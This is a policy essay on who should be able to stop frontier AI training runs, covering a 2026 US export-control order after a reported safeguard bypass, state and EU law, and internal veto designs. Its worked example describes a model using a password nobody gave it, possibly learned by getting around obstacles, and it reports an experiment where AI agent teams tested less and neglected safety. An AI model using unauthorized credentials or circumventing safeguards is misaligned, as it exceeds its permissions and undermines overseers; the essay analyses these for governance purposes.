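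The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia.

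Both grounds were open to challenge. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick 12 questions, including what technical evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when to restore access.

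On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls altogether. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Fortune reported that Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

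### Was the government right?

The case shows that a government can act quickly. Commerce acted the day after Amazon's warning, while OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents had been doing on the internet.

The evidence on competence is less favourable. In one case, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and Fortune reported that officials still maintained the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. But if Anthropic was right, the order was a false alarm, because it removed one company's product over a danger that other companies' products still posed.

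A cabinet secretary said no, acting on a report from a company with its own interests. The government had specialists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, they tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. Nothing published shows whether anyone consulted them before the letter went out.

The government also had little means of dispelling suspicion of a political motive, because the order was unpublished and had no stated test for lifting it. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that some people therefore wondered whether the government was singling the company out. No public evidence settles the question.

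The order restricted access to finished models and did not stop any training. But Mayer Brown warned that, read broadly, it might require a company to get a licence for foreign employees to develop or maintain its AI systems. Frontier laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a similar order on an unreleased model could make its training very hard to continue.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

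### What existing laws require

European rules come closest to covering the decision to train. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

Companies that sign the code's safety chapter commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also divide up responsibility for risk. For example, a board committee might oversee risk, while the heads of research and product are responsible for the risks their teams create. Another senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and cannot also run research or product development, so the head of pretraining could not hold that role.

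But the risk monitor gets no veto, and the company judges whether the risk is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models, including by restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal. Those powers cover models on the EU market, so a company could still train a model in California and keep it in-house.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, including how they review risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. They must send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It applies to models before release,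 but it doesn't require anyone to approve a training run before it starts or specify who inside the company must be able to stop one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The version that legislators first passed would have banned the release, but not the training, of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor dropped the ban and made the law similar to California's, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

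### Must the government prove the danger first?

Congress has passed no comparable federal law. Duball reported in September that Trump opposed one and that Congress was at an impasse. Democrats will control both houses from January. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Democratic senators are preparing a comprehensive bill. The bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

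The proposals differ most over who has to prove what. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Such a test would probably have prevented the June order, since the government would have had to defend its evidence before a judge. But it would also require the government to prove the danger, as Thiokol's engineers were expected to do the night before the Challenger launch. In the earlier worked example, a run should stop once the chance of harm passes 1%. A judge might well decide that a 2% chance is not "imminent", especially if the harm could occur only months later, after someone had stolen the model.

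Amodei's November essay went further than his company's draft. He proposed that government agencies, or outside firms they license, test frontier models for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. As Parekh reads the essay, the government could then block an internal training run as well as a release, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Another principle would let a qualified agency hold back models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Parekh thinks the two proposals together come close to requiring a licence to train, because the agency would not have to show that a disaster was imminent.

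The two documents also differ on state laws. The October draft would have overridden some of them, though Anthropic said it would rewrite the clause. Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, leaving states free to be stricter in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

Courts could also influence training without blocking any run, by making companies pay for the harm they cause. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. Liability should make chief executives more careful, but a company can't pay more than it owns, and a lawsuit comes after the damage. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want liability alongside regulation.

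### Who would say no under the new proposals?

| Proposal | Who could stop a run | How they would know enough |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, November 2026 | A government agency | Its own tests or those of licensed firms, and evaluators inside the company |
| OpenAI's leaders, November 2026 | Nobody named | Not specified |
| *Coordinated Pausing*, 2023 | The developer whose model fails a test, then its rivals | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
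| Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025 | The board of a single national project | Technical experts on the board, and a safety case at each stage |

Amodei proposes to address outsiders' lack of knowledge with embedded evaluators, who come from outside the company but work inside it with much the same access as employees. The proposal is modeled on bank supervision, in which government examiners work on site. An evaluator who sees the training logs does not need a veto if the agency that has one will listen, but the Secretary of Commerce had no such evaluator to call in June.

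Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. The arrangement is voluntary for now, so the company can end it. Even legally protected evaluators could grow too close to the company hosting them, as the Halden experiment with reactor crews suggests. The nuclear regulator's on-site inspectors also did not prevent the trouble at the Davis-Besse plant.

Amodei also wants the law to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Anthropic's own version is a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. A wait like this gives people time to examine the model without anyone having to object first, but it helps only if someone has the authority to extend it when they find a problem.

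Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's. Parekh reports that they called for shared limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, which companies would raise only as they proved their safeguards. They did not say who would judge the proof or what would happen to a company that ignored a limit. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models in September. The public learned of this about two months later, too late for an outsider to influence the decision.

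The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar gap in a plan that OpenAI published earlier that year. The plan was far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would assess it. Those parts matter most for a veto, because an agency can't enforce a threshold without a way to measure the danger.

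*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) shows how shared limits might work between companies. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They examine the danger, add protections and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The first company to stop therefore loses less ground to its rivals. The scheme depends on that company reporting the danger, since the others can't respond to a failed test they never hear about.

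Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could employ people who understand the technology and decide in advance which results should stop a run. But a regulator or the companies themselves would still have to enforce those standards by vetoing a run.

In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme for a single government project, a board of technical experts would have legal power to refuse each stage. This design combines knowledge and authority better than the others, and with only one project, no domestic rival could gain from a refusal. But the board would need experts who can judge the most advanced models, and most people with that experience work at the companies or used to. They would be independent only if they held no shares in those companies and had no job there to return to.

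An American agency would also have little power over a run in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to draw up joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. Without verification, an American official deciding whether to block a run would have to guess what Chinese developers were doing, and the company seeking permission would have a strong incentive to encourage the most alarming guess.

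## How could a lab divide these powers, and what would it cost?

An outside regulator will usually hear of trouble in a training run after the company's own staff do. So even a company that needed a licence to train would have to decide who on its staff could stop a run in the middle of the night, and who could restart it.

### One warning and five ways to handle it

A hypothetical company is five weeks into an eight-week reinforcement learning run on 100,000 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, each idle day would cost $4.8 million. Every night, software tests the latest checkpoint on 1,000 tasks. At 2 a.m. one Tuesday, it raises a warning because the model used a password that nobody gave it in six of the tasks, up from none the week before.

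Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the model had already been doing this in six tasks out of 1,000, the probability of a clean result the week before would have been only about one in 400. Something has changed, either in the model or in the test. The head of reinforcement learning suspects that an engineer left the password in a shared file and the model assumed it was part of the task. The safety officer suspects that training has been rewarding the model for getting around obstacles. Finding the cause will take several days, and the company has promised customers the model in six weeks.

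| Design | Who acts in the first hour | Who decides in the first week | Who can restart the run | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leads decide, safety staff advise | The research lead on call | Head of reinforcement learning | Head of reinforcement learning | The leads explain the warning away |
| Safety officer holds a veto | The officer or a deputy | The officer | The research leads, once the officer lifts the veto | The officer stops too many runs, or is afraid to stop any |
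| Both must agree | Either of them | The two together | The two together | Each relies on the other, or they deadlock |
| Chief executive decides on written advice | Staff on call, if a standing rule lets them | Chief executive | Chief executive | The launch date outweighs the advice |
| Board committee decides | Management, because the committee cannot meet in time | The committee, at an emergency meeting | The committee | Members decide late, and on management's account of events |

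Under any of these designs, the company could let whoever is on call pause the run at once, as oil companies do. An hour's pause would cost only about $250,000. The designs differ more over the following week, when someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to restart.

### Leaving it to the research leads

The head of reinforcement learning knows who changed the test last week and can probably find out by morning whether the password was in a shared file. Her veto would also be hard to dismiss, because it would go against her own interest and the company would struggle to continue without her. This is the strongest argument for giving capability experts the veto. In the earlier worked example, an accurate and unbiased lead also did better than a less accurate specialist.

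*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) also makes the people closest to a risk responsible for it. Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, adapts a model that many banks and other listed companies use. At an AI company, the research leads would manage the risks of their own projects, and the chief technology officer or chief scientist would be ultimately responsible. Risk managers and lawyers would support and challenge the research leads, but not decide for them. Internal auditors would check everyone's work and report to the board.

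Critics of the model say that the challengers often lack the skills for the role, and may not realise that they see only what the people they are checking choose to show them. In the invented case, the safety staff might receive a note that reads "fault in test, now fixed" and never see what the training had rewarded.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, although 75% of respondents in a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries said their organisation followed it. The evidence for internal audit alone is somewhat better. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units, though risk may not actually have fallen.

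### A veto for the safety officer

The case for giving a safety specialist the veto rests mainly on three arguments. First, the specialist isn't responsible for finishing the run. Second, it is the specialist's job to ask whether the model will use stolen passwords again once it has access to real systems, and a veto makes the training team answer with records rather than reassurances. Third, if a disaster would be bad enough, catching one more dangerous run is worth many false alarms.

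Few companies have tried this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies on having an executive risk officer, and eight scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, but the graders could not tell whether its officer was there to make decisions or to challenge them. The difference matters because an officer who approves a run becomes partly responsible for it and may then be slow to admit that it has gone wrong.

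Researchers may also do fewer checks of their own if they expect the officer to catch mistakes. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, raise this worry about a committee that helps assess risks. They suggest clear expectations and suitable incentives. The company could, for instance, require the research lead to sign a written assessment before the officer sees the evidence. If the officer then found something the lead should have found, the lead would have to explain the omission.

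An officer who never vetoes a run may be afraid of losing the post or may never have seen a dangerous run, and outsiders can't tell which. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn against judging control by the number of stops, because that would reward needless ones. They prefer to count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them. They also want companies to test a stop under independent observation, or to admit that they have never used or tested one. The invented company could stage a false warning every few months and time how long the run takes to stop.

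Safety staff who spend their days on approvals can lose touch with technical work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that few people understand both AI and auditing, and suggests training people from each field in the other. A company could also rotate the officer's staff through the training teams, though the officer should probably stay out of the rotation to keep some independence from those teams.

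### A safety lead for teams of AI agents

A recent experiment gives some support to naming one responsible individual, although its subjects were AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had teams of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had one target for catching cases and another for limiting costs, and could not meet both. For comparison, a single agent running on the same model did the whole job.

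The teams usually did worse on safety. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Agents in teams tested the finished system less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, and their statistical analysis suggests it accounts for most of the gap on this task. The link was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles.

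On the sepsis task, telling every agent it was responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did telling agents to refer concerns to the manager. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with power to change any file, worked for three models but unevenly for the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined the safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

The experiment does not show that a safety officer would have the same effect on people. The agents had no salaries or careers to protect, and all of them ran on Anthropic's models. The safety lead could also repair the software, while a veto only blocks a run.

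### Two signatures

If the research lead and the safety officer must both agree to resume the run, either can keep it paused. The decision then draws on both her knowledge of the test and his suspicion of the training. But if they still disagree on Friday, someone has to break the deadlock. If the chief executive does that, he or she will in practice decide every hard case.

Sharing power can also make it unclear who is responsible. Schuett quotes a common criticism of having several layers of control: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". One answer is to have the two people sign different statements. The lead could certify that her team has found and fixed the cause of the warning, and the officer could certify that the remaining danger is within the company's written limits. Each would be responsible for a particular claim, and neither could say they had relied on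 the other's signature.

### One accountable executive

A week's stop would cost $34 million, endanger a promise to customers and help the company's rivals. Carrying on might produce a model that breaks into other people's systems. Weighing all of this is the chief executive's job rather than either specialist's. The chief executive can also move staff onto the problem, warn the government or postpone the launch. If the decision turns out badly, everybody knows who made it. Few other arrangements would do as well on these points.

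Another reason to separate judging the danger from deciding what to do about it, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, is that mixing the two can distort the assessment. In 1983 the US National Research Council distinguished risk assessment, which describes a danger as accurately as possible, from risk management, which involves value judgements about what to accept. The council did not recommend separate staff for each, because they might communicate less. Hastings-Woodhouse would still separate them in a government AI project. A dedicated team would estimate the probability of each kind of harm at every major checkpoint and meet the other teams often, perhaps weekly. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody has a well-established method for such estimates.

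In the invented case, the team might estimate a 2% chance that the finished model will use stolen passwords outside tests. The chief executive would then have to explain in writing why 2% was acceptable. An executive with customers waiting may accept the risk too easily, and the specialists could only object, as NASA's did in 2006. Their advice may also become milder if it reaches the chief executive through the research leads' boss. To prevent that, the lead and the officer could each write directly to the chief executive and send the board a copy.

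### A committee of the board

A board committee's refusal is hard for management to ignore because directors can dismiss the chief executive. But directors work part-time and depend on managers for most of their information. To address this, Schuett proposes an internal audit team that is independent of management and reports directly to the board. Auditors could do little on the night of the warning, but they could later check whether staff had followed the rules and given the committee complete information. However, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors.

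Companies have also set up separate ethics boards, with mixed results. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, amid protests over some of the members. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. As of 2023, according to Schuett and colleagues, Meta's Oversight Board was the only such board that could make binding decisions, and its decisions were about posts on Facebook and Instagram.

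That board's rules show why a committee would struggle to respond to an overnight alarm. Except in an imminent emergency, the board must give two days' notice of a remote meeting and eight weeks' notice of one in person. Waiting two days would cost the invented company $9.6 million. A committee can also fail to decide because too few members attend, and the default then determines whether the run continues or stays paused.

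A board is better suited to decisions it can schedule. Williams and Freund suggest in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic could require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level. A company could require the same approval before starting its largest training runs.

### What experts told a survey

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how far they agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Fifty-one replied, about half from such companies and most of the others from universities, think tanks and non-profits. Some questions were optional, so fewer people answered them.

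| Companies should... | Somewhat or strongly agreed | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before training | 94% | 51 |
| Pause development if they detect dangerous capabilities | 92% | 51 |
| Have an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board | 86% | 51 |
| Have at least two people make critical development and deployment decisions | 84% | 38 |
| Have a permanent risk committee on the board | 81% | 37 |
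| Have a chief risk officer, a senior executive responsible for risk management | 79% | 38 |

Few people disagreed with any of these, though about one in ten answered "I don't know" about the risk committee and the chief risk officer. Company staff supported pausing less strongly than the others did, averaging 1.4 against 1.9 on a scale from −2 to 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

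The survey is better evidence that experts want these posts and committees than that they want anyone to hold a veto. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether a chief risk officer should be able to stop a run, or who should win if the officer and the research leads disagreed. Their examples for the two-person rule included changes to training data, which is a narrower decision than whether to continue a run. They suspect that the general wording raised agreement, and accept that they probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey.

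### What makes a veto real

The safety officer needs the training data, the record of what the training rewarded, and the model's logs from before and after the change to tell a misplaced password from a learned habit. A company may withhold this information, send it late, or hide the important part in a long document, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier warn about ethics boards. Direct access lets the officer check the records without having to request them from the company.

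The officer also needs staff and computing time to run new tests. Reserving 1,000 chips for the eight weeks would cost about $2.7 million. The company would recover that if faster tests shortened its pauses by 13 or 14 hours in total. Managers can easily cut the reserve when chips are scarce, so the company should commit to it in advance. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic make a similar commitment to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals.

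Protection from dismissal has to limit the grounds for it as well as set the procedure. Schuett and colleagues would let a company remove an ethics board member only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision. The same rule could protect a safety officer, provided that only the board of directors could apply it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that an objector's pay and promotion should not depend on whether the decision goes ahead. They would also keep objectors' names out of the public record, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it. An engineer whose research lead threatens to fire her for objecting could go to the internal auditors, who could take the case to the board.

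The company could have avoided the 2 a.m. argument by deciding before the run to pause if the model used an unapproved password in more than two of the 1,000 tasks. But a written limit can tempt people to deny that the model has reached it. Williams and Freund report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its rules in February 2026. Crossing a threshold could have required very expensive protections or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare one crossed. People have less reason to dispute the results if the limit triggers only a two-day pause.

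Each stop should have a time limit, perhaps 72 hours, so that the officer cannot block a run by never finishing the investigation. If the run restarts automatically when the time runs out, the research leads only have to wait. But if it stays paused while the dispute goes to the chief executive or the board, both sides have a reason to settle it.

Anyone who overrides the veto should give written reasons before the run restarts, with a copy to the board. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier suggest a stronger rule for ethics boards, under which directors could override a decision only with the same voting majority the ethics board had reached. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Any later review should judge the decision rather than its outcome. Otherwise executives may avoid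 hard decisions to protect their records, like surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients.

### False alarms, delay and rivals

Suppose mistaken vetoes stop the hypothetical run twice a month, for 12 hours each time. The company would waste $4.8 million of the $144 million it spends on chips that month, or about 3%. A single mistaken two-week stop would waste far more, so it makes sense to let many people order a short stop but only a few extend it.

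Closer checking also slows releases. Schuett points out that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, and fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. But Schuett adds that a company can also lose money by hurrying. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 9% of its market value, or $100 billion, after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration, although a fall in the share price may be temporary.

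The harder objection is that rivals will carry on, which is the reason Anthropic gave for loosening its own rules. Williams and Freund at first reacted badly when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, because they thought the change made the release of dangerously risky models more likely. They later concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it would not honor.

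This objection is weak against a stop of a few days, since even the closest rivals are usually weeks or months apart, but it is much stronger against a stop of several months. A safety officer can say how dangerous the run looks, but can't judge better than anyone else what a rival will do with the time. That is a good reason to let the chief executive or the board decide on a long stop, as long as the run stays paused until they have answered the officer in writing.
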